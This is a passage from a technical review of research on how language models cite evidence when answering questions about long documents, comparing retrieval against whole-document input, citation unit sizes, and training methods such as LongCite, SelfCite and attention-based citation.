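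Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. When GLM-4 cited sentences while writing, retrieval helped most on the part of the test with the longest texts, where F1 rose from 47.1 to 76.3. On shorter single documents, it rose from 73.6 to 86.3. When the answers were identical, using chunks raised F1 by 33 points on the longest texts and by 17 on the shorter ones. But these parts of the test also contain different kinds of questions, so length may not be the only cause.

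Length hardly mattered for the short documents in the first comparison. The correlation between document length and evidence quality was never stronger than −0.24 for any model that cited from the full document, and GPT-4 showed no reliable correlation. Models also didn't generally overlook evidence in the middle of a document, although they cited the beginning of government reports too often. None of these five studies lengthened the same documents step by step and tested both setups at each length, so they can't show when retrieval starts to help.

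### How many facts a question needs, and how well the search finds them

The number of facts an answer needs explains much of the difference in answer quality. Natural Questions, one of the datasets in the comparison by Buchmann and colleagues, consists of real Google searches that a single paragraph can answer. On these questions, four of the five models answered better with two retrieved paragraphs than when they cited from the full document. GPT-4 scored 58 with the retrieved paragraphs and 51 with the full document. Summaries need facts from the whole document, and all five models did worse on them with retrieved paragraphs.

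GLM-4 shows a similar contrast. With 40 retrieved sentences, its correctness fell by only two points on questions about a single document. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually combine facts from two documents, it fell from 76.3 to 53.3. DuReader, which also has questions with several documents, showed no loss, so the drop probably depends more on whether the answer needs a particular combination of passages than on the number of documents.

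Retrieving chunks instead of sentences can make up for some of the loss. On HotpotQA, GLM-4 scored 69.8 for correctness with 40 chunks and 53.3 with 40 sentences. Chunks hold more text and also keep neighbouring sentences together, so this comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

The effect of search quality is clearest in the test where Banerjee and colleagues added paper titles to the search index and changed nothing else. The search covered about 281 papers. On the answerable questions, GPT-5's score rose from 0.473 to 0.607, compared with 0.757 when it had the 11 whole papers. Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.490 to 0.587, compared with 0.623 with the whole papers. All five models tested improved but remained 0.04 to 0.15 below their whole-document scores.

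The researchers conclude that poor retrieval caused about half of the whole-document setup's lead. They attribute the rest to lost context, such as definitions and links between paragraphs. Lost context is a plausible cause, but some of the remaining gap must also come from evidence the model never received, because even the improved search found all the gold paragraphs for only 61% of questions. The smallest gaps are within the margin of error of about 0.07.

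The effect of search quality on citations is less clear, because the test with titles measured only answers. The concussion study varied how much the search returned but not the quality of the search. The reranking test by Xu and colleagues suggests that better passages often lead to better citations, but it did not include a whole-document setup.

### What the choice of score explains

The studies' results also differ because they measure different things. Retrieval showed its largest gains in tests of whether the cited text supports the statement, and its largest loss in the concussion study, which measured whether the model cited everything on a list. In the lease example, an answer that misses the first-year rule can have citations that fully support its statements and still score badly against gold evidence.

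A support score can still measure a real improvement. When GLM-4 added citations to finished answers, the statements were the same in both setups, and the model found better support in the smaller selection of text. The problem arises when retrieval also changes the answer, as in the summaries of government reports, where citation F1 rose by four points while correctness fell by half.

The choice of score also doesn't explain the differences between models in the study by Buchmann and colleagues. With ten segments instead of the full document, GPT-3.5 improved on both the datasets scored by support (from 50.7 to 55.0) and those scored against gold evidence (from 54.0 to 57.3), while GPT-4 got slightly worse on both. But each dataset had only one kind of evidence score, so a difference between the two groups could come from the documents or the questions. None of the five studies reports both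 a support score and a score against a fixed gold list for the same citations in both setups, so it's unknown how much of the apparent benefit of retrieval for citations would remain if missing evidence lowered the score.

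## How much text each citation should point to

With either setup, a developer has to decide how much text each citation covers. Single sentences seem the natural choice because they leave the reader little to check, and because fixed-length chunks can cut a sentence off partway. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GLM-4 also cited better from a whole document with numbered sentences than with chunks of 128 tokens.

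But a single sentence can include irrelevant text and still leave out something the reader needs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the example of a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the answer begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981, the reef faces threats" and then lists them. More than half of the sentence is irrelevant, and it doesn't name the reef. They would cite only the opening words, together with an earlier clause that names the reef. Of the 800 examples they annotated by hand, 120 needed one whole sentence, 280 needed only part of a sentence, and 400 needed several separate fragments. They built the set to cover all three situations, so these figures don't show how common each one is in practice.

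### The same documents in six unit sizes

Wang and colleagues tested whether small units also make it harder for the model to cite. Four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, none trained specifically to cite, answered the 585 English questions in LongBench-Cite. The models always had the complete document, so a poor search couldn't affect the results. Only the numbering changed, with each number standing for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive sentences.

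Larger units usually mean more cited text, so the researchers grouped the models' 60,976 statements by the number of sentences cited and compared unit sizes only within each group. Within a group, the average number of cited sentences was similar across unit sizes. For example, Llama-70B's statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences averaged 19.1 with two-sentence units and 18.2 with eight-sentence units.

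The table shows citation F1 for each group, first with the smallest units available and then with the best unit size. Unit sizes, in sentences, are in brackets. The smallest units in the last two groups are two or four sentences long because models rarely cited that much text one sentence at a time.

| Sentences cited | Llama-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 0.461 (1), 0.564 (4) | 0.563 (1), 0.725 (4) | 0.507 (1), 0.687 (4) | 0.508 (1), 0.751 (4) |
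| 8–15 | 0.375 (1), 0.625 (4) | 0.451 (1), 0.686 (8) | 0.372 (1), 0.667 (8) | 0.497 (1), 0.756 (8) |
| 16–31 | 0.536 (2), 0.548 (8) | 0.551 (2), 0.738 (16) | 0.398 (2), 0.677 (4) | 0.393 (2), 0.773 (8) |
| 32–63 | 0.448 (4), 0.636 (16) | 0.612 (4), 0.849 (8) | 0.495 (4), 0.688 (32) | 0.718 (4), 0.751 (16) |

The best size was four or eight sentences, about the length of a paragraph, in 12 of the 16 cases. The largest possible size was four sentences in the first group, because a statement that cites at most seven sentences can't use an eight-sentence unit, and eight in the second. In nine cases, the best size was the largest the group allowed, so F1 might have kept rising with larger units. The table is therefore better evidence that very small units score badly than that a paragraph is ideal.

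Across all statements, going from single-sentence units to the size with the best citations raised each model's citation F1 by 18% to 59% but changed answer correctness by only −2.3% to +4.4%. Correctness fell more in some groups. For example, for Llama-8B's statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences, it fell from 0.817 with two-sentence units to 0.634 with eight-sentence units. But the overall figures are more reliable, because the judge gives each answer a single correctness score and an answer's statements can fall into several groups.

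Wang and colleagues also argue that small units harm large models most. In the group with 16 to 31 cited sentences, the gain from the best unit size rose steadily from 2% for the smallest model to 97% for the largest. The pattern wasn't consistent in the other groups, and the largest model gained least in the group with 32 to 63 cited sentences. Unit size also changed which model ranked best. In the 16-to-31 group, GPT-OSS-120B came last with two-sentence units and first with 16-sentence units, while Llama-8B dropped from second to last. Anyone choosing a model from a published citation ranking should therefore check what unit size the test used.

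### Summaries and scattered facts

The best size also depended on the task. These are Llama-70B's citation F1 scores for statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences.

| Task | 2 sentences | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions combining articles (HotpotQA) | 0.315 | 0.602 | 0.565 | 0.459 |
| Questions from real conversations (LongBench-Chat) | 0.129 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.443 |
| Summaries of government reports (GovReport) | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.879 | 0.901 |
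| Factual questions on one document (MultiFieldQA) | 0.494 | 0.795 | 0.775 | 0.821 |

A sentence in a summary often condenses a whole passage, so a large citation unit suits it. HotpotQA questions depend on particular facts from different places, and large units add a lot of surrounding text to each one. For HotpotQA statements with four to seven cited sentences, Llama-70B did best with single sentences (0.524), only slightly ahead of four-sentence units (0.516). The lease question is more like a HotpotQA question than a summary, because sentences 12 and 31 are far apart.

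Using a fixed unit size for each task raised F1 by 16% to 30%, about 73% of the gain from picking the best size every time with hindsight. A developer whose users mostly ask for summaries might therefore choose larger units than one whose users look up clauses, but would need some scored examples of their own to set the size.

### Near misses and diluted evidence

The researchers propose two reasons why larger units help. First, the model sometimes finds the right part of the document but cites a neighbouring sentence, and a larger unit can include both. If the evidence is in sentence 12 and the model would have cited sentence 13, a unit covering sentences 9 to 16 still contains the evidence. Second, larger units keep together sentences that depend on each other. In one of the researchers' examples, a statement about Alberic III needs three consecutive sentences as evidence, but the model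 cites only the one that names him. When the three form one unit, citing it includes all the evidence.

The other mechanism works against very large units. As a unit grows, the relevant sentences make up less of it, and the researchers think the irrelevant text distracts the model from evidence it would otherwise find.

Splitting F1 into precision and recall supports this account. For GPT-OSS-120B's statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence units to 0.85 with 16-sentence units. Recall rose until units reached eight sentences and then fell. Precision rose steadily with unit size in 15 of the 16 cases, and recall peaked and then declined in 15 of the 16.

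But precision would rise with unit size even if the model didn't cite any better. Suppose one cited sentence in six is relevant, and the relevant ones are scattered at random. A two-sentence unit then has a 31% chance of containing a relevant sentence, and a 16-sentence unit has a 95% chance. Relevant sentences usually cluster, so the real effect would be smaller. Even so, precision could rise from 0.31 to 0.85 without near misses.

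Recall may also have fallen because the largest unit in each group leaves room for only one citation. For example, a statement with 16 to 31 cited sentences can cite only one 16-sentence unit, because two would make 32. In the lease, sentence 12 would be in the first unit and sentence 31 in the second, so no statement in this group could cite both. Recall would then fall even if the model weren't distracted. The task scores fit this explanation. When units grew from eight to 16 sentences, Llama-70B's F1 fell on HotpotQA, where evidence is scattered, and rose on summaries.

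### Does a lenient score explain the gain?

Larger units still get higher precision when the amount of cited text is the same. If a model cites sentences 9 to 16 and 25 to 32 of the lease for the full statement about notice and the first year, the F1 is 1 when they are counted as two eight-sentence units but 0.22 when they are counted as 16 single sentences.

This may also explain why GLM-4 did better with sentences. Zhang and colleagues count a run of consecutive sentences as one citation, so GLM-4 could cite a paragraph when necessary without losing points. If only sentence 12 matters, a citation to sentences 11 to 13 is fully precise under their formula, but its precision is 1/3 under the formula that Wang and colleagues use, which counts each sentence separately. GLM-4's fixed-length chunks were also worse units than the later study's chunks, which always contained whole sentences.

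Wang and colleagues accept that precision favours large units. They reply that recall doesn't have this bias, because the judge scores all the cited text together, and that recall still falls at the largest sizes. They also argued in an earlier version of the paper that a model able to pick out single sentences would cite only the relevant ones and keep its precision high. Their recall argument is a good one against very large units, but it doesn't show that paragraphs are better than sentences. That would require recall to improve as units grow from one sentence to four or eight.

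In 12 of the 16 cases, recall peaked at a smaller unit size than F1 did, so the extra F1 at the best size came from precision. In seven of the 16, recall was highest with the smallest units available. Recall and F1 peaked at the same size in only four cases: GPT-OSS-120B with 4 to 7 and with 16 to 31 cited sentences, Llama-70B with 16 to 31, and GPT-OSS-20B with 32 to 63. A lenient precision score can't account for the better recall in these four.

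Recall can also be misleading, because a judge may accept text that is on the right subject but too weak for the claim. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, paired a claim that a cited passage supports with a slightly stronger version that it doesn't. In one example, the passage gives the number of people each Ebola patient infects as about 1.5 to 2.0, while the stronger claim gives it as 2.0. When asked an ordinary question about support, four recent judge models failed to score the supported claim above the stronger one in 47.2% of cases, counting ties as failures. When they were asked about the strength of the evidence, the rate fell to 24.5%. The test didn't vary the length of the passages, so it doesn't show whether judges are more lenient with long ones, but a comparison of unit sizes should still use the stricter prompt.

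### Are the statements comparable?

The model determines how much text each statement cites, so statements that cite the same amount may differ in other ways. Among Llama-70B's statements with 8 to 15 cited sentences, those citing eight-sentence units cited 8.0 sentences on average, so nearly all of them cited one unit. Those citing single-sentence units cited almost ten separate sentences on average. A statement that needs ten sentences may be unusually complicated, or the model may have had trouble locating the evidence. Either would lower the statement's score regardless of unit size.

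The comparison often leaves out good sentence-level citations. If a model cites only sentences 12 and 31 for the lease question, the statement goes in the group with two or three cited sentences. With eight-sentence units, citing the same evidence takes two units, or 16 sentences, so the statement goes in the group with 16 to 31. The main analysis also excludes statements that cite exactly one sentence, because no larger unit can match them, although these citations are the best argument for small units.

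The sample sizes suggest this matters. In the group with 8 to 15 cited sentences, Llama-70B produced 1,077 statements with eight-sentence units and only 339 with single sentences. The researchers reply that they measure how good citations are when they occur, not how often they occur. But a developer choosing a unit size needs to know how all of a system's citations will score, including the short ones.

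The overall comparison, with gains of 18% to 59%, avoids this problem because it includes every statement. But it doesn't control for the amount of cited text, and precision still favours the larger units. The group with two or three cited sentences is also less affected, since citing that many is ordinary. In that group, Llama-70B's F1 rose only from 0.506 with single sentences to 0.588 with two-sentence units, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.376 to 0.655 and 0.437 to 0.734).

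The most convincing evidence for larger units is probably GPT-OSS-120B's result on statements that cite four to seven sentences. Recall was highest with four-sentence units, even though each statement could then cite only one unit. Citing four to seven single sentences is also less unusual than citing ten. But this result covers only one model and one group of statements. A cleaner test would add neighbouring sentences to each citation, as suggested earlier, and rescore recall, because it would compare identical statements.

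These results may also not apply to models trained to cite single sentences, like those of Zhang and colleagues. If near misses are the main problem, training could reduce them.

### Citing a document and its exact words together

A citation can also point to two amounts of text at once. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, describe a method called FullCite, in which the model follows each claim with the identifier of a document and a word-for-word quotation from it. They tested three versions:

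- In the prompt-only version, the model gets instructions and nothing checks the result.
- In the constrained version, software limits the model's next token at every step, so that a quotation can contain only words that follow one another in the document.
- In the repaired version, the model writes freely, and software replaces a slightly wrong quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document. The paper calls this "posthoc", although the model has already chosen what to cite.

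Two small open models answered questions from ASQA, BioASQ (biomedical) and ExpertQA (32 fields). Each pair of figures gives the F1 for choosing the right documents, then the F1 for quoting the right passage.

| Model and version | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 33.9, 12.8 | 58.1, 6.2 | 56.4, 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, constrained | 74.6, 55.1 | 43.4, 17.4 | 65.8, 27.2 |
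| Qwen3-8B, repaired | 81.0, 61.9 | 49.3, 24.2 | 53.9, 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompt only | 18.2, 12.4 | 36.6, 28.8 | 42.2, 16.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, constrained | 39.4, 30.0 | 38.9, 20.8 | 56.1, 27.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, repaired | 53.2, 41.8 | 43.4, 20.9 | 44.2, 30.1 |

The models were better at finding the document than the passage in every row and on every test. This fits the idea that models locate evidence roughly, but choosing a document was also much easier than finding a few words, because each question came with only 1.6 to 5 documents on average. Like other scores based on gold evidence, the passage score can also be low for good passages that aren't in the gold set. When GPT-5.4 judged the citations directly, it gave all three versions high average scores for support.

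Correcting quotations can't explain all of the repaired version's gains. On ASQA, Qwen3-8B's document score also rose, from 33.9 to 81.0, and fixing a quotation doesn't change which document the model cited. The constrained and repaired versions let the model try again, up to three times, when a citation was invalid, and they produced more citations. But if every attempt failed, the system replied that it couldn't answer from the documents, which happened about 40% of the time on ASQA.

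With both versions, the models still tended to cite the start of the input. Each BioASQ question came with five documents, but 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested only two small models and didn't train either to cite, so larger models may do better on all of this.

For a single contract, the larger unit would be a clause or paragraph. The model only needs to cite a sentence number, and the software can highlight that sentence within its paragraph. Because the model doesn't quote the text, there is no quotation to correct. If the citation is off by one sentence, the reader can find the right one next to it, and can also see what a word like "it" refers to.

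### One size for searching, another for citing

When a model answers from retrieved chunks, the search often compares the question with the same chunks that the model reads and cites. The study of six unit sizes tested only the size of the cited unit. Its models always had the whole document, and Wang and colleagues say they didn't test how unit size interacts with a search that misses evidence. Their results therefore give no reason to cut a document into four- or eight-sentence chunks for searching.

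*Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025) found that the best chunk size for searching was 64 to 128 tokens when answers were short facts, and 512 to 1,024 tokens when they were descriptive or technical. On SQuAD, a set of short factual questions, the top result was right for 64.1% of questions with 64-token chunks. On NewsQA, which asks about news stories, the best figure was 55.9%, with 512-token chunks. *Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026), which describes an assistant for the Rubin Observatory, explains why both extremes cause problems. A chunk that is too small may match the question but leave the model without enough context to answer it. The embedding of a very large chunk covers so much that it no longer resembles a specific question.

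Developers can avoid the compromise by searching small pieces and giving the model the larger passages that contain them, which is called parent-child or small-to-big retrieval. The version in *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) searches pieces half as long as the chunks it returns. In *A-RAG* (2026), the search compares the question with single sentences and returns only short extracts. The model has to open the full chunk before it answers, and it can open the neighbouring chunks if something seems missing.

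*Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a system with a much larger difference between the text it searches and the text it gives the model. It searches pieces of about 320 tokens and gives the model passages of up to 3,500, with boundaries that follow the document's own headings, pages and tables. In a test on 180 documents with 25,050 questions, the first result was right for 68.6% of questions, and one of the first ten was right for 92.8%. A model wrote each question from a particular page, so the questions may share more wording with the text than real ones would. The test measured only the search, so it doesn't show whether the larger passages improve answers or citations.

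The citation unit can then be smaller than either of the others. If the sentences in each passage are numbered, as in the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, the model can read a whole section and still cite sentence 12. The prompt should allow ranges so the model can cite three consecutive sentences when a statement needs all of them.

Larger passages fill the prompt quickly. Ten results from ten different passages of 3,500 tokens would total 35,000 tokens, more than many whole documents. At 20 tokens a sentence, the entire lease has only 800 tokens, so it would fit in one such passage, and any search that found sentence 12 could also return sentence 31. In a 100-page contract, the exception could easily be in a different passage, and the search would have to find it separately.

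## Training models to cite single sentences

Larger citation units help models that haven't been trained to cite. A developer who wants single-sentence citations can train the model instead. Small models trained to cite have done so better than much larger models that were only instructed to.

### Using a search to build the training data

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the behaviour a developer wants. To teach sentence-level citation, Zhang and colleagues needed thousands of long texts, each with a question, an answer and exact citations. They had GLM-4 produce these with CoF, their method of adding citations to a finished answer. The full pipeline has four steps:

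1. GLM-4 reads a long text and writes a question about it, then answers the question in a separate request. The instructions ask for several kinds of question, including summaries, lookups and questions that combine facts.
2. Software cuts the text into chunks of 128 tokens and searches them with each sentence of the answer. It keeps up to ten chunks per sentence and about 40 in total. GLM-4 then divides the answer into statements and cites chunks for each one.
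3. GLM-4 narrows each cited chunk, together with its neighbours, to the ranges of sentences that support the statement, or replies that it found nothing relevant.
4. The software discards the example if fewer than 20% of the statements have citations, because GLM-4 may have answered from memory.

The researchers started with 50,000 documents of up to 128,000 tokens, mainly in English and Chinese, and ended with 44,600 examples. Each example contains the whole document, the question and the cited answer, but not the list of retrieved chunks, so retrieval is needed only to build the data. The trained model reads the whole document and writes its answer and citations in one step.

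The search looks for text that resembles the answer, so it may miss a definition that the answer relies on but doesn't mention. A model trained on many such examples could learn to leave definitions uncited too.

### What the trained models learned

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, on these examples and 76,000 ordinary chat examples to produce LongCite-8B and LongCite-9B. On LongBench-Cite, LongCite-8B had a citation F1 of 72.0 with snippets averaging 85 tokens, and LongCite-9B had an F1 of 69.2 with snippets averaging 91 tokens. With instructions alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7 and GPT-4o scored 65.6.

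Both models even scored higher than GLM-4 did with CoF (65.8). Their advantage over large models varied across the benchmark. Compared with GLM-4 citing while it wrote, LongCite-8B scored 20 points higher on the part with the longest texts and 16 points higher on HotpotQA, but 2 points lower on DuReader and 9 points lower on government reports, where GLM-4 cited longer snippets.

To test whether the citations also improved the answers, the researchers trained each model on the same questions and answers without citations. The table gives average correctness, with the maker's own chat version for comparison.

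| Model | Maker's version, no citations | Fine-tuned without citations | Fine-tuned with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 67.6 | 71.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 70.8 | 65.6 | 70.4 |

Training with citations raised answer scores by 4 to 5 points over training without them. The paper's text reports gains of 16% and 28%, but those figures match only the results on government reports. Its table shows average gains of 7% and 9% across the whole test. For GLM-4-9B, training with citations only recovered what ordinary fine-tuning had lost, so it's safer to conclude that citations improved the training data than that they improved on the original model.

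Zhang and colleagues compared answers by hand and concluded that citation numbers help a model keep track of which parts of the document it has covered. Models trained without citations relied more on the beginning of the document. This would explain why summaries of government reports improved most, although the explanation comes from reading examples, not a separate test.

The form of the training citations also mattered. The researchers labelled the same answers in two ways, with CoF, which cites chunks first, and by retrieving single sentences directly. GLM-4 scored similarly when it cited with either method. But when the researchers trained GLM-4-9B on each kind of label and tested it on the longest texts, F1 was 63.6 with CoF and 50.1 with direct retrieval. They think the scattered sentence numbers from direct retrieval, such as 3, 7 and 15, are harder to learn than continuous ranges.

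Removing the last filtering step had a smaller effect, lowering F1 from 63.6 to 61.2, almost entirely because precision fell. The model trained on answers without citations scored 6.3 when instructed to cite, so training on long documents doesn't teach a model to cite them.

### A reward based on removing text

LongCite trains a model to copy example citations but doesn't score the citations the model writes itself. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores these using the model's own probabilities. If a citation is necessary, removing the cited sentences should make the statement much less likely. If it is sufficient, the statement should remain likely when the model has only those sentences.

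Let *D* be the document, *E* the cited sentences and *s* the statement. Write p(*s* | *D*) for the probability that the model writes *s* when it has *D*, the question and the earlier part of its answer. The two scores are:

drop = log p(*s* | *D*) − log p(*s* | *D* without *E*)

hold = log p(*s* | *E*) − log p(*s* | *D*)

When they are added, the two terms for the full document cancel:

reward = log p(*s* | *E*) − log p(*s* | *D* without *E*)

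The reward therefore compares the cited sentences alone with everything else in the document. Suppose the model, given the whole lease, has a 0.20 probability of writing "A tenant can end the lease on three months' notice, but not in the first year". The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Sentences cited | Probability with only these sentences | Probability without them | Drop | Hold | Reward |
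|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 31 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 4.6 | −0.1 | 4.5 |
| 12 only | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.3 | −2.3 | 0 |
| 12, 31 and 5 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 4.6 | −0.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 to 40 | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The reward clearly penalises the second row for omitting sentence 31. It hardly penalises the irrelevant sentence about rent in the third row, and it is highest for citing the entire lease. A system that uses this reward therefore needs a separate limit on citation length.

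Repetition can also lower the reward. If sentence 14 repeated the notice rule, removing sentence 12 would leave the rule in the document, so citing sentence 12 without sentence 14 would earn less. Like a support score, the reward takes the statement as given, so it wouldn't show that an answer had overlooked sentence 31.

The reward measures which text influenced the model's answer, while LongBench-Cite measures whether the cited text supports the answer. The two can differ when a model has already learned a fact in training, because removing the passage that states the fact may barely change the probability of the answer.

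### Choosing among samples and training on the choice

The simplest way to use the reward is best-of-N sampling. After LongCite-8B writes a statement, it produces ten alternative citations, and the software keeps the one with the highest reward without changing the statement. The software rejects any citation totalling more than 384 tokens unless it is a single sentence.

In one example, a statement in a summary should have cited sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report. The model first cited 303, 305 and 306, which had a reward of 0.547. One of the alternatives cited the correct three sentences and had a slightly higher reward, 0.578. However, the method can only choose from the citations the model generates, and an average of only 4.8 different citations per statement remained after the software removed duplicates.

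Sampling and scoring take time with every answer, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the better citations. They took 2,000 documents and questions from the LongCite data and had LongCite-8B write new answers. Each training pair contained the same answer twice, once with the original citations and once with the best-of-ten citations. They then used a method called SimPO to make the second version more likely than the first.

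The preferred citations tended to be longer, so the model could have learned simply to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the rejected version until both cited the same number.

| Version of LongCite-8B | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| As the researchers reran it | 73.8 | 84 |
| With best-of-ten sampling | 77.5 | 93 |
| After preference training | 77.9 | 106 |
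| After preference training, with sampling | 79.1 | 95 |

Preference training alone provides 4.1 of the 5.3 points gained, with no extra work when the model answers. It did not reduce average correctness, which was 69.6 before the training and 69.8 after.

The researchers tested the parts of the method on HotpotQA. In this table, F1 is for HotpotQA only and citation length is for the whole benchmark.

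| Method | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 64.1 | 84 |
| Best of ten, longest citation | 65.1 | 140 |
| Best of ten, drop only | 66.6 | 93 |
| Best of ten, hold only | 67.0 | 93 |
| Best of ten, full reward | 68.8 | 93 |
| Best of ten, full reward, limit of 256 tokens | 66.4 | 85 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the best-of-ten citations | 68.4 | 99 |
| Preference training | 71.5 | 106 |
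| Preference training without balanced lengths | 60.5 | 153 |
| Preference training on 8,000 examples | 64.4 | 195 |

Longer citations account for only some of the gain, because the version with the 256-token limit still beat LongCite-8B with citations of almost the same length. Without balancing the lengths, preference training made the model worse than it had been at the start. Increasing the training data to 8,000 examples made citations much longer and removed most of the improvement, so developers should monitor citation length as well as F1 during training.

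The method uses no human labels in the preference stage, but it still relies partly on existing annotations. LongCite-8B had already learned from GLM-4's citations. The researchers also used the LongCite citations to shorten documents of more than 25,600 tokens, cutting the sentences furthest from the cited ones first.

They also tried replacing GLM-4's examples with 11,000 that Llama-3.1-8B labelled using ContextCite, a method that repeatedly removes random sets of sentences and estimates how much each sentence affects the probability of a statement. Trained on these examples, the model reached an F1 of 65.7, or 71.5 after preference training and sampling. But its correctness was 64.6 after the first stage, compared with the 71.7 that the same paper reports for the original Llama with citations. That 71.7 is puzzling because Zhang and colleagues had measured only 52.1 for the original Llama,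 and the discrepancy makes the gain in correctness from LongCite's training look less certain.

ContextCite also showed that a model not trained to cite may use the right evidence without being able to cite it. Llama-3.1-8B's own citations had an F1 of 19.7. ContextCite used 256 removal tests per statement to find citations for the same model's answers, and these scored 68.9. Running that many tests is too slow for most products, but the result suggests that a faster way to measure which text a model uses could replace some of the training.

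### Reading citations from attention

Attention may provide such a measure. A model has many attention heads, each of which weights the input differently. *Reading Citations from Attention* looks for the head whose weights best show which sentences support the answer. The paper is an anonymous submission to the Association for Computational Linguistics, so it may not have passed peer review.

To choose the head, the researchers ran a model on 200 examples from the LongCite data and used embeddings to match clauses in its answers to source sentences. A head scored well if its highest weight fell on the matching sentence while the model wrote the clause. It lost points for concentrating its weight on one sentence when the clause had no match.

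The model then answers new questions without any instruction to cite. For each clause, software adds up the head's weights on each source sentence and converts them to shares that total 1. It subtracts a measure of how widely the attention is spread:

score of sentence *j* = share of sentence *j* − *H* / log *M*

*H* is the entropy of the shares. It is 0 when one sentence has all the attention and log *M* when all *M* sentences have equal shares. The software cites a sentence if its score is above −0.7 and its share is more than half the largest share.

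Suppose a clause about the lease gives sentence 12 an attention share of 0.5, sentence 31 a share of 0.4, and the other 38 sentences equal parts of the remaining 0.1. The spread is 0.35. Subtracting it from each share gives sentence 12 a score of 0.15 and sentence 31 a score of 0.05, and the software cites both. If the opening words "There are two points to consider" spread attention equally over all 40 sentences, each sentence has a share of 0.025 and the spread is 1. Each then scores −0.975, so the software cites nothing.

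The paper reports citation F1 scores of 82.7 to 86.4 on LongBench-Cite, using GPT-4o as the judge and the same scoring rules as Zhang and colleagues. The averages for its own tests match averages weighted by the number of questions, while the figures from Zhang and colleagues weight the five parts equally. The table below weights all parts equally, which lowers the paper's range to 80.1 to 85.6.

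| Model | Writes its own citations | Embedding search adds them afterwards | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.3 | 65.6 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 66.7 | 81.4 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | Not tested | 85.6 |

These gains are large, and the answers don't change. But other differences from earlier tests may have helped. The software splits answers into clauses or sentences instead of having the model mark its statements, and a short clause is easier to support than a statement that combines several facts. The researchers also set the threshold of −0.7 using 50 questions from the benchmark itself. They don't report citation length, so part of the score might come from citing more text.

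In one example from the paper, the question is which city had the gate that a panel of a striding lion stood near. The answer, Babylon, depends on two sentences, one placing the panel near the Ishtar Gate and the other placing the gate in Babylon. Qwen3-8B cited neither when it wrote its own citations, but the attention method found both.

In another example, LongCite-8B generates the statement that an ice hockey game took place in an arena completed in 1998. It cites a sentence describing the arena, which the attention method replaces with a sentence about where the game took place. The researchers present this as a correction, but neither sentence includes the year 1998, the answer to the question.

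The paper's limitations section is another reason for caution, because it discusses merging model adapters, which is an unrelated subject. The results are promising but not settled until somebody repeats the test with the same statements and reports citation length.

A developer also needs access to the attention weights, which usually means running an open model. Fast versions of attention don't expose the weights, so the quickest solution at present, as Buchmann and Gurevych note, is to run the finished answer through the model again.

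### Combining several signals

Buchmann and Gurevych use attention as one part of Citention, which combines it with search and the model's own citations. Each method gives every source document a score, and a weighted sum decides which documents to cite:

combined score = *w*₁ × score₁ + *w*₂ × score₂ + ... + *b*

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training examples, but the language model doesn't change. The score for the model's own citation is the probability the model assigned to it. Two search methods compare the documents with the question and answer, one by matching words and the other by using embeddings. Of the three attention methods, one counts all heads equally, another uses the 16 best, and the third learns a weight for each head by testing how removing documents affects the answer.

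On CiteControl, these were the average shares of the known evidence that each method cited for correct answers:

| Model | Own citations | Own citations and attention | Own citations and search | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.3 | 72.5 | 83.7 | 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 89.2 | 91.2 | 91.1 |

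Most of the gain for the two 8B models came from questions that need several documents. On those that chain two to four facts, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 54.3 to 80.9. Attention was best at finding the document that contained the answer, and embedding search was best at finding the documents needed for the earlier steps.

However, the scoring favours the combinations. They always cite one more document than the question requires, which doesn't lower their score because it measures only recall. A model writing its own citations can stop too early. A real system also wouldn't know how many documents a question requires, so it would have to decide when to stop.

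### Citation markers that carry a passage's meaning

Training can also change how the model represents a citation. In the usual format, "[3]" refers to a different passage in every prompt, so the model has to work out the connection each time. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the number with a special token that represents the passage's content, using the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in the passage as its embedding.

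As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be an ordinary word or a citation. If it is a citation, the model compares its current internal state with each passage's embedding and cites the closest match. The training also encourages the model to attend to earlier citations as it continues the answer.

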